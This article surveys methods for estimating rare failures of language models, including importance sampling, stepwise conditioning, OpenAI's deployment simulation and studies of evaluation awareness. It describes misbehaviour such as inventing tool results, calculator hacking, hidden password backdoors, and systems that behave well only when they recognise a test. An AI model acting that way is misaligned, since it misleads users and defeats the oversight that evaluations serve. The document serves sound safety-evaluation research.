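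Their remedy is to train the model to reduce the forecast's error, so that its riskiest replies follow the line more closely. In one version, the forecasts improved but the highest probability of a leak rose from 0.11 to over 0.5, because a model can also become more predictable by becoming worse. When they blocked training signals that would raise a prompt's risk, the squared error on new passwords fell by a factor of about 60 and leaks became far rarer. This training needs large sets of prompts that include risky ones, so it helps most when a developer has to make many forecasts from small test sets.

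### Making failures common and correcting for it

To estimate how rarely a model gives harmful replies to one fixed query, a tester can alter the model so that those replies become common, count them, and then work out how rare they were before the change. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply it to chatbots in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*.

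Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives the reply x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if it is not. The probability of a harmful reply from the original model is the sum

P = Σ p(x) h(x)

over all possible replies. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

P = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

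The original model's failure probability can be written as an average over replies from the altered model, in which each harmful reply x counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure. Here p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models produce x. To estimate this average, the tester draws k replies from the altered model, adds up the weights of the harmful ones and divides by k. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can.

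Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and the altered model gives it once in ten. Among 1,000 replies from the altered model, about 100 are harmful. Each harmful reply has a weight of 0.0001/0.1, or 0.001, so together they count as 0.1 of a failure. Dividing by 1,000 gives the original rate of 1 in 10,000. A tester who drew 1,000 replies from the original model would have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

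Angell and colleagues build the altered model by recording the original's internal activity on harmful and on safe examples and taking the difference between the two averages. They then add a multiple of that difference to the model's activity as it writes. To keep the altered model close to the original, they blend the two models' probabilities or switch back to the original after the first part of the reply. The estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

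They also showed why one reply per query provides little information. They gave five models 313 harmful requests that the models had been trained to refuse, without using tricks to get around the safeguards. They first took one reply to each request, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, and then drew 10,000 replies to each with the usual randomness.

| Model | Requests that drew a harmful reply in one attempt | Requests that drew at least one in 10,000 attempts |
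|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes how safety training makes undesirable replies rare. They can still appear if someone asks often enough.

Some of the increase could come from mistakes by the program that judged the replies. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 safe replies, those mistakes alone would produce at least one "harmful" reply for 63% of requests. But if its error rate was the same for every model, it wrongly flagged at most about 2 in 100,000 safe replies, because a higher rate would have pushed Olmo above 17.9%. False alarms at that rate could account for only a small part of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B.

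Slightly rewording a request can reveal failures that thousands of repetitions of the original would miss. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of almost every request, without trying to get around the safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about 1 in a million in the original wording and 19% in the riskiest paraphrase. The lower figure is less certain, because they checked their method against only 10,000 sampled replies per request, too few to confirm a rate that low. Even so, an estimate for one wording is clearly a poor guide to another.

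Angell and colleagues used extreme value theory to predict the highest risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were accurate. But they had split 7,725 paraphrases at random, so almost every request had versions in both the seen and unseen sets. The test shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

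### Harmful replies that the altered model rarely gives

Importance sampling gives the right answer on average over many runs, but the estimate from a single run can be far off. Suppose the original model has two harmful replies. It gives reply A once in 100,000 attempts and reply B nine times in 100,000, for a total of 1 in 10,000. The altered model gives A 20% of the time but B only once in 10 million attempts. In a run of 1,000 replies, the tester sees about 200 copies of A and estimates the total at 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the true rate. The tester would see no sign of the error in the data. If B did appear once, which is very unlikely, it would have a weight of 900, and the estimate would jump to 90%.

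Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this problem under-coverage. It gets worse as replies get longer, because a reply's weight is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If one model gives every token a probability 10% higher than the other does, its probability for a 100-token reply is about 14,000 times higher.

Building the altered model can also be circular. Angell and colleagues need examples of harmful replies to build theirs, and a tester may have none if the failure is rare enough. Yang and colleagues instead adjust the model's weights step by step towards something that tends to accompany the failure. For an agent that might gain extra permissions and then delete data, they suggest training it towards issuing the delete command. Producing many harmless attempts matters little, since those count as zero,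 but it matters a great deal if the training misses some of the ways the failure can happen. A penalty keeps the altered model from concentrating on a few easy ways to fail.

They tested this on more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For events between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, in the setting that was easiest to verify, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even when training was counted. The estimates were still rough. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, 95% of them typically fell within a factor of 16 of the truth. If the true rate were 1 in 100 million, that range would run from about 1 in 6 million to 1 in 1.6 billion. The larger of the two models they tried had only 2.6 billion parameters.

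Yang and colleagues monitor the weights during training for signs of problems, but they acknowledge that the weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". They also tried Dorman and colleagues' method, which explores by making local changes to existing replies. It found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000, although such events existed.

All these methods need the model's weights or exact probabilities, which outside testers often lack. They also cause failures on purpose. With a chatbot, this only produces more unpleasant text that must be stored safely, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that causing many severe failures can itself be dangerous. This is one reason they prefer extrapolation.

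### Splitting one rare event into several

A chance of 1 in 10,000 is the same as four chances of 1 in 10 in a row. This is the idea behind stepwise conditioning, which measures a rare event as a series of commoner ones. If F₁, F₂ and so on up to F are increasingly severe events, each of which includes the next, then

P(F) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × … × P(F given the step before it).

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use this formula in a method called RareTrap, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Among other things, they asked how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write a reply of 6,000 tokens or more, which wastes computing power.

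They began with 1,000 random prompts and found that the longest tenth of the replies had at least 492 tokens. They kept the 100 prompts behind those replies and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the reply below 492 tokens. This gave a new set of 1,000 prompts, all with long replies, and the longest tenth of these had at least 1,022 tokens. The next round raised the threshold to 2,243. In the last set, 23.3% of the replies reached 6,000 tokens, so the estimate was

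0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233,

or about 1 in 4,300. Since each round reused 100 prompts, the whole process took 3,700 runs of the model. Among 3,700 purely random prompts, there would have been a 42% chance of not seeing a single reply that long.

RareTrap needs only prompts and replies, so outsiders can use it on closed models. In four comparisons with direct sampling, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the margin of error. Eshra and colleagues don't claim accuracy for probabilities much lower than those they could check.

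The result also depends heavily on what counts as a random prompt. RareTrap draws a list of 200 random numbers and turns it into 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a second language model. Few people would write prompts like these, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them. When Eshra and colleagues changed the second model, the estimates moved by up to two orders of magnitude. For one Nvidia model, the probability of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with another. The researchers therefore describe their results as "controlled reference measures, not as estimates of deployment prevalence". The results can be used to compare how often two models give very long replies to the same artificial prompts, but not to estimate how often either will do so for customers.

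A similar idea works for the replies to one fixed query. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) have the model write part of many replies, then sample more continuations of those that seem most likely to end in the rare event. They sample only from the original model, so they don't need to build an altered one.

Stepwise methods need a way to measure how close each attempt is to the failure. Length is an ideal measure when the failure is a reply that reaches 6,000 tokens, because a 2,000-token reply is a third of the way there. But an agent either deletes the customer database or leaves it alone, and there may be no useful measure of how close it came to deleting it.

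### Estimates from inside the model

Every approach that searches for failures struggles when failing inputs are hard to find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) illustrates this with a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a particular output, but we can estimate that a random input gives it with a probability of about 1 in 2^256 by treating the output as random. Wu and Hilton wanted similar estimates for language models, based on the model's internal activity rather than examples of failure.

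Wu and Hilton studied very small models, with one to four layers, that always choose the most likely next token. The inputs were sequences of randomly drawn tokens, and the rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

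Their main method based on internal activity splits the model's activity on each input into two parts. It assumes the parts vary independently and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 real inputs yield about 4.3 billion artificial combinations. The estimate is the share of combinations that would make the model choose the token. Suppose the model chooses the token only when both parts have an unusual value, and each value occurs on 1 input in 1,000. The method then estimates a rate of 1 in a million, but the true rate is 1 in 1,000 if the two values always occur together and zero if they never do.

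In Wu and Hilton's comparison, importance sampling over inputs gave better estimates than the other approach, and both beat direct sampling. But before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, partly because many estimates were exactly zero, which their scoring rule could not handle. A developer who needed an estimate would not have the true probabilities to fit the formula to.

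*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts zeros. For the rarest events, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's method based on internal activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, especially for the rarest events.

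Parulekar and Liu added a method that applies stepwise conditioning to the internal activity. Its estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered from one token to the next. It generally scored best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, Wu and Hilton's method based on internal activity beat it because that method tended to overestimate. The best method depends on what the estimate is for. Someone deciding whether to release a dangerous model might prefer the one that overestimates, while someone with a limited budget for investigating alarms might not.

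The differences for the rarest events are partly noise. An event with a probability of one in a billion happens only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the "true" probability is uncertain by about half. Methods that work with internal activity can also find a pattern of activity that would cause a failure but that no actual text produces. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds, and nobody has shown that the rankings hold for models with more than four layers.

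### Failures outside the sample

Each of these estimates is a rate over a set of possibilities the researchers chose, and it can be accurate for that set without applying outside it.

| Work | What the estimate is a rate over | Examples of what it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | Queries from the same source as the test set | Kinds of query that the test set lacks |
| Angell and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, Liu and colleagues | Replies to one fixed query | Other queries, including paraphrases |
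| Eshra and colleagues | Prompts made from random numbers | The prompts that people write |
| Wu and Hilton, Parulekar and Liu | Random token sequences | Natural text, and failures that take more than one token |

A developer can bring the test set closer to real use, for example by replaying past conversations, but even a close match can miss rare failures. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two query distributions can be as similar as anyone likes, by standard measures, and still differ by any amount in how risky their worst queries are, if the deployment is large enough. Suppose one query in 10 million always makes the chatbot fail, and the test distribution leaves those queries out. The two distributions are almost identical, but at a billion queries a day, the tests miss 100 failures daily.

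The methods fail more completely against a hidden trigger, such as the 20-character password that a programmer hid in a chatbot's software to make it print the customer database. Without the password, the probability of printing the database is zero, so there are no near misses to extrapolate from. Importance sampling on an ordinary question explores other replies to that question, none of which involves the password. Stepwise conditioning cannot approach the password gradually, because a message with 19 of the 20 characters right gets the same reply as one with none.

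Wu and Hilton hoped that estimates from internal activity might one day help with models that behave well only during tests. A tester would choose a distribution that gives every possible input at least a tiny probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe. For the password, that chance could be calculated exactly. A random string of 20 letters and digits matches it about once in 7 × 10^35 attempts. This estimate would be correct, but it would not measure the risk from the programmer, who knows the password and can print the database at any time.

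## Testing on samples of real use

The most direct way to make test inputs resemble real ones is to take them from real use. Before the customer-service chatbot gets a new model, its developer can give that model the questions that customers asked the old one and count the mistakes. If customers keep asking the same sorts of questions, the share of wrong answers estimates the failure rate under the deployment distribution, meaning how often different inputs occur in actual use.

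Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) report the fullest published test of this idea in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In a method they call deployment simulation, they used new models to replay ChatGPT users' conversations, then compared the results with what those models did after release.

OpenAI's usual safety tests can't provide such a forecast because they use unusually difficult prompts. One test, Challenging Prompts, consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave an unacceptable reply to 21% of the test's harassment prompts, but only about 0.06% of its replies to ordinary users broke the harassment rules. The test result is useful for comparing models, but it is more than 300 times the rate in actual use.

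### From old conversations to a forecast

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.4, the researchers drew users' messages at random from conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They cut off each conversation after the chosen message, and GPT-5.4 wrote a new answer to replace GPT-5.2's.

An automated audit searched the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. For each known kind, another model marked violations according to fixed instructions, and the share of answers it marked became the forecast. After the release, the researchers applied the same instructions to real conversations with GPT-5.4.

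The simulation covers only one answer per conversation, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model and what that model would do next. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. They came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out conversations with business customers, conversations through outside developers' software and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply to only part of OpenAI's traffic.

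They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of deception or poor work, such as inventing the results of a search or claiming to be working on a task in the background.

The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, and replaced them on 20 April after improving the simulation. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April, so they couldn't have adjusted the forecasts to match them. They later corrected two errors, and both corrections made their method look worse by comparison.

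### How good the forecasts were

A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. Nine kinds of forbidden content also appear in Challenging Prompts, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), and Challenging Prompts correctly predicted 7 (54%).

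Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were about extremism. No model had failed any of its extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 times. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times, so neither did much better than chance.

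The simulation also forecasts numerical rates. Across 60 forecasts, the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a real rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 in 100,000.

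The correlation is less impressive because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. A forecaster who assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would also have ranked most of these kinds correctly. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for that assumption.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would score better than the assumption of no change. It did for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse, so the results did not support their prediction.

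| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 13 | 11 | 32 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

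*Rates per 100,000 replies.*

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better where behaviour changed a lot. Its forecasts were more accurate than the old rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. That comparison favours the simulation, because the old rate is by definition wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 for each of the 11. A developer also doesn't know before release which behaviours will change that much.

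Still, the simulation can sometimes predict a rise, which the old rates can never do. It correctly forecast that false reports about tools would triple. The last behaviour in the table, which the researchers call calculator hacking, also tripled, but the simulation had forecast a fall of about 85%, so its forecast was 21 times too low. Before the release, no one could have told from the two forecasts which one to trust.

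The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low for 12 of the 20 behaviours, including 8 of the 11 kinds of forbidden or harmful content. A developer who used them to decide on a release would have underestimated the risk for most of the behaviours.

### Changed conversations and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because users of the new model have different conversations, or because the model runs differently in the test than in the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release. Let r(X→Y) be the violation rate when model X answers messages that users sent to model Y, and r(X) the real rate for X. Then

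r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The left side is the total error. The first factor on the right compares the same model on old and new conversations in the same test environment, so it measures the effect of the changed inputs. The second compares a replay with reality for the same model and period, so it measures how faithful the environment is. The two can partly cancel if one is above 1 and the other below.

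The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Since the forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated answers with different software from the real product's, a problem they have since fixed.

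That is encouraging, because engineers can fix a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.4 replaced a similar model in the same product after about three months, so users' conversations had little time to change. The factor of 2.5 may not hold for a release that changes what people use the system for.

A single model's violation rates often varied more from week to week than between one model and the next. Some of this variation may reflect changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long stretch of past use, but they think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

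OpenAI has continued to use the method. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in April, calls the method "still experimental" and warns of sometimes significant biases. By June, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), replays of GPT-5.5's own conversations were off by a median factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Those figures measure only the error from the simulated environment. OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

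The June report compares two simulations with each other, instead of one simulation with reality, to reduce the effect of such biases. If the environment halves the rate for both the old and the new model, the ratio of the two rates is still right. The comparison doesn't help if the environment affects the two models differently.

### When the system uses tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. Suppose an employee asked a coding agent to repair a program last month. The files have changed since then, and a web service that was down may be working again. Giving an untested model access to live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

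Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator could see the original run, so it could repeat a result when the new model issued the same command. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the task, look up past tool responses, and read from network services without changing anything.

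To check the simulator's realism, the researchers showed a judge model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra resources, the judge mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had refined the simulator over eight rounds against this kind of judge, which may be why it did so well.

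OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower win rates for the simulated run in later tests, at 42% of comparisons for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and 42.6% for its successor. Both tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of GPT-5.4, so the simulator may not have got worse. Even a continuation that looks real can differ from what the actual tools would have returned.

To test GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the tasks came from OpenAI's own staff, and OpenAI warns against treating the result as a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

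There is some evidence that such comparisons can predict real changes. The simulation had indicated that Sol would take serious unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' actual use of Sol.

### Whether a replay looks like a test

Another advantage of real conversations over written tests is that they contain fewer signs of being a test. A system that recognises a test may behave differently in it, and the results are then a weaker guide to real use. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of conversations and tasks and asked it to classify each as real use or an evaluation.

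It classified 98.9% to 100% of the material from every group of traditional evaluations as tests. These evaluations included coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. It also classified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, mostly because some users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. OpenAI reports that the figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%.

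Obvious clues that a conversation was a test included exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". The researchers also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being evaluated for alignment and thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it. These signs appeared in simulated conversations at rates within a factor of 2.6 of those in real ones, but they were at least 60 times as common in scenarios designed to tempt the model as in real conversations.

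For this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. The close match does not clearly carry over to a newer model working as an agent. In the replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of evaluation awareness in the reasoning of 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The original runs came from several models, so differences between models, rather than the simulation, may explain part of the gap. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

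### What outsiders can do with public conversations

OpenAI can't hand its users' private conversations to outside evaluators, so the researchers instead tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Participants got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting the collectors publish what they wrote.

The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show a given misbehaviour less often, they were right 63.9% of the time.

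In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour, and found a correlation of 0.65 between the rates on public chat data and the real rates. Testing on WildChat also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although no model in the original conversations could have shown it. Old conversations can therefore reveal a new model's misbehaviour if the questions still give it an opportunity to occur.

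WildChat is a poor guide to how agents behave. The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to using tools and completing tasks as for the others. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll withheld it from the judge, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from 3.6 to 4.0 times. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since the final answer may not show that the model had doubts. Outsiders also lack the records of real use they would need to check a forecast after release. Sheahan and Carroll could establish how well WildChat works only because they had them.

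Public conversations let anyone compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to look for misaligned answers. For 11 of the models, the ranking almost matched one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios. But GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models. A second judge, o3, gave nearly the same ranking, but this does little to rule out bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

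### What old conversations leave out

A forecast can match the later measurement even if both are wrong, because the same judge produced both. A judge that misses every paraphrased leak before release will also miss them afterwards, so the two rates will match. For several kinds of misbehaviour, the judge also relies on the model's written reasoning. If that reasoning no longer reveals what future models intend, both rates could fall while the behaviour stays the same.

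The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has passed one test. Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind that the researchers knew of in these releases, and the audit would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1. But it was the most common misaligned behaviour in that model, so this is little evidence of whether the audit would find a rare one.

For GPT-5.4, the audit found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. The researchers conclude that no such behaviour occurred more often than about 3 times in 100,000. They assume that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. At a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that rate would occur almost 30,000 times a day.

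OpenAI does not expect the method to measure known kinds of misbehaviour that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. By the rule of three, the sample would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including the failure at least once. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for the oversampling, as other researchers do to estimate rare failures.

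Sampling and correction cannot supply inputs that did not exist when the conversations took place. Suppose the old customer-service chatbot could only answer questions, and the new version can also pay refunds. The old conversations show how customers asked about refunds, but not the tricks that fraudsters will try once the chatbot can send them money.

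## When a system can recognise a test

The developer can add fraudsters' new tricks to the tests, but this may not help if the chatbot can tell a tester from a customer. Suppose it refuses every improper refund request that looks like part of a test, but grants 1 in 100 of the rest. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 10,000 on its failure rate, and after a million, 3 in a million. The failure rate with real customers is still 1 in 100, so the extra tests have only made the developer more confident in a wrong estimate.

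An ordinary rare failure has some chance of turning up in each new test. If a chatbot changes its behaviour whenever somebody tests it, the failure has no chance of turning up. The chatbot doesn't need to intend to deceive anyone. It may have learned to be careful with the complete, formal sentences that testers write but not with the hurried ones that customers write.

### Systems that behave alike under test

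Santos-Grueiro's impossibility theorem covers systems that can recognise a test. An evaluation is a finite procedure that can produce only certain histories, which are sequences of inputs and actions. A hypothesis θ describes a system's behaviour completely by giving the probability π(a | h, z) of each action a after a history h, given a clue z about the system's situation, such as the wording of its instructions. Santos-Grueiro calls a system evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on a clue that carries any information about whether it is in a test. Most other researchers use the term for the ability to recognise a test, whether or not this affects the system's behaviour.

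The theorem assumes that the evaluation covers finitely many histories and that systems are flexible enough to act on the clue. It also assumes that two systems exist which act identically on everything the evaluation can produce but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no behavioural test within that evaluation can tell the two apart.

The proof calculates the probability that each system produces a given test record. It multiplies the probabilities of the tester's input and the system's response at each step, then averages over the clues that occur in tests. The tester follows the same procedure with both systems, and both respond with the same probabilities, so every record is equally likely from either one. Any rule for judging the records therefore gives both the same chance of passing. A pass shows only that the system belongs to a class whose members all behave alike under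 that test. That class can include some systems that behave well only in tests as well as some that behave well everywhere.

The proof depends mostly on the assumption that two such systems exist. It doesn't need the clue, since the two could differ on an untested input, as in the general argument about finite tests. The clue does change the remedy. A tester can eventually try a missing input, but that may not help when a system acts on a clue, because it can answer the same question differently in a test and in use.

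Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with simulated agents that cross a 10-by-10 grid containing deadly lava. In the 1,000 test layouts, guardrails always mark the bridge. In use, only half the layouts have guardrails, though the lava is just as deadly. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes the safe path where guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut where they are not.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
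|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids it only where guardrails are dense | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs, so the agents failed nine and eight times in the tests. Another 100,000 runs with guardrails would not have distinguished the agents, but ten runs without guardrails almost certainly would have. Santos-Grueiro also describes an agent that doesn't seek shortcuts but can't navigate without guardrails, and it would pass the same tests.

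The agents behave this way because someone programmed them to, so the simulation shows what is possible, not how often it happens. The same is true of a demonstration in which a small language model learned to choose between two harmless answers depending on whether its instructions said it was being tested. It chose correctly on every new prompt, but on only 15.9% when the instructions were reworded. Santos-Grueiro takes the fact that the model was easy to train as evidence that a preference for simple rules won't keep such behaviour out of models. That goes too far, since the training examples explicitly rewarded the behaviour.

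### How far behaviour can differ

A system can act on a difference between tests and use only if it can detect one. Santos-Grueiro uses this to bound how much the system's behaviour can differ between the two. Let V be the largest difference in any action's probability between tests and use. Let I be the information, in nats (the unit based on natural logarithms), that everything the system can see gives about whether it is being tested or used. If tests and use are equally common, I ranges from 0, when the system can only guess, to ln 2 (about 0.69), when it can always tell.

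The system's action depends on the setting only through what the system can see, so the action cannot carry more than I nats of information about the setting. With tests and use equally common, the information in the action is

½ KL(P_test ‖ M) + ½ KL(P_use ‖ M).

P_test and P_use are the probabilities of the actions in each setting, M is the average of the two, and KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Both P_test and P_use differ from M by at most V/2 on any set of actions, and by exactly that much on some set. A result called Pinsker's inequality says that KL is at least twice the square of this largest difference, which makes each term at least 2(V/2)², or V²/2, before halving. So V²/2 is at most I, and

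V ≤ √(2I).

Suppose the system's only clue is a detector that flags 55% of tests and 45% of real use. Then I is about 0.005, and V is at most 0.1. If the detector instead flags 99% of tests and 5% of real use, close to the rates for traditional tests and real conversations in OpenAI's study of replayed conversations, I is about 0.565 and the cap on V is 1.06. This cap rules out nothing, because V is a difference between two probabilities and can never exceed 1.

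Even a cap of 0.1 is weak compared with an ordinary test result. Ten thousand tests without a failure limit the failure rate under test to 3 in 10,000, but with this cap the rate in use could still be 10 percentage points higher. Limiting that possible difference to 3 in 10,000 would require *I* to be below 0.000000045.

Testing detectors gives only a lower limit on I, but the bound requires an upper limit. A working detector proves that the information is there, but the failure of other detectors doesn't show that I is small enough, because they may have overlooked a clue that the system can use.

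Imperfect recognition does help the tester, though. Suppose a chatbot misbehaves at some fixed rate, but only when the 99% detector raises no flag. The detector raises no flag on 1% of tests, so some failures will show up in testing. It raises no flag on 95% of inputs in real use, so the chatbot fails 95 times as often there. Ten thousand clean tests then limit the failure rate in use to about 2.9%, and more tests would lower that limit. The tester must know the detector to make this calculation, and a system that misbehaved only on the clearest signs of real use would be harder to catch.

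### What models can recognise

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues published the first systematic measurement of how well models recognise tests. They showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. The score, called AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1.

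Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including tests that companies currently use to assess new models. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The two studies used different transcripts, so their scores don't show a trend. A model that scores 0.89 must have some cut-off at which it flags at least 53 percentage points more of the tests than of the real transcripts. A system that acted on this distinction could behave very differently in tests and in real use.

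Part of what the models recognise may be unrelated to testing. Every model, whichever company made it, rated real transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the writer explained 11.25% of the variation in ratings of real transcripts. The wording of the question also affects the results, and a set of questions chosen for one model can understate another's score by up to 0.08.

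Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because they ask it directly. The limit holds only if the model answers honestly, since a model that concealed its ability would get a low score. Nobody has tested whether models answer honestly here.

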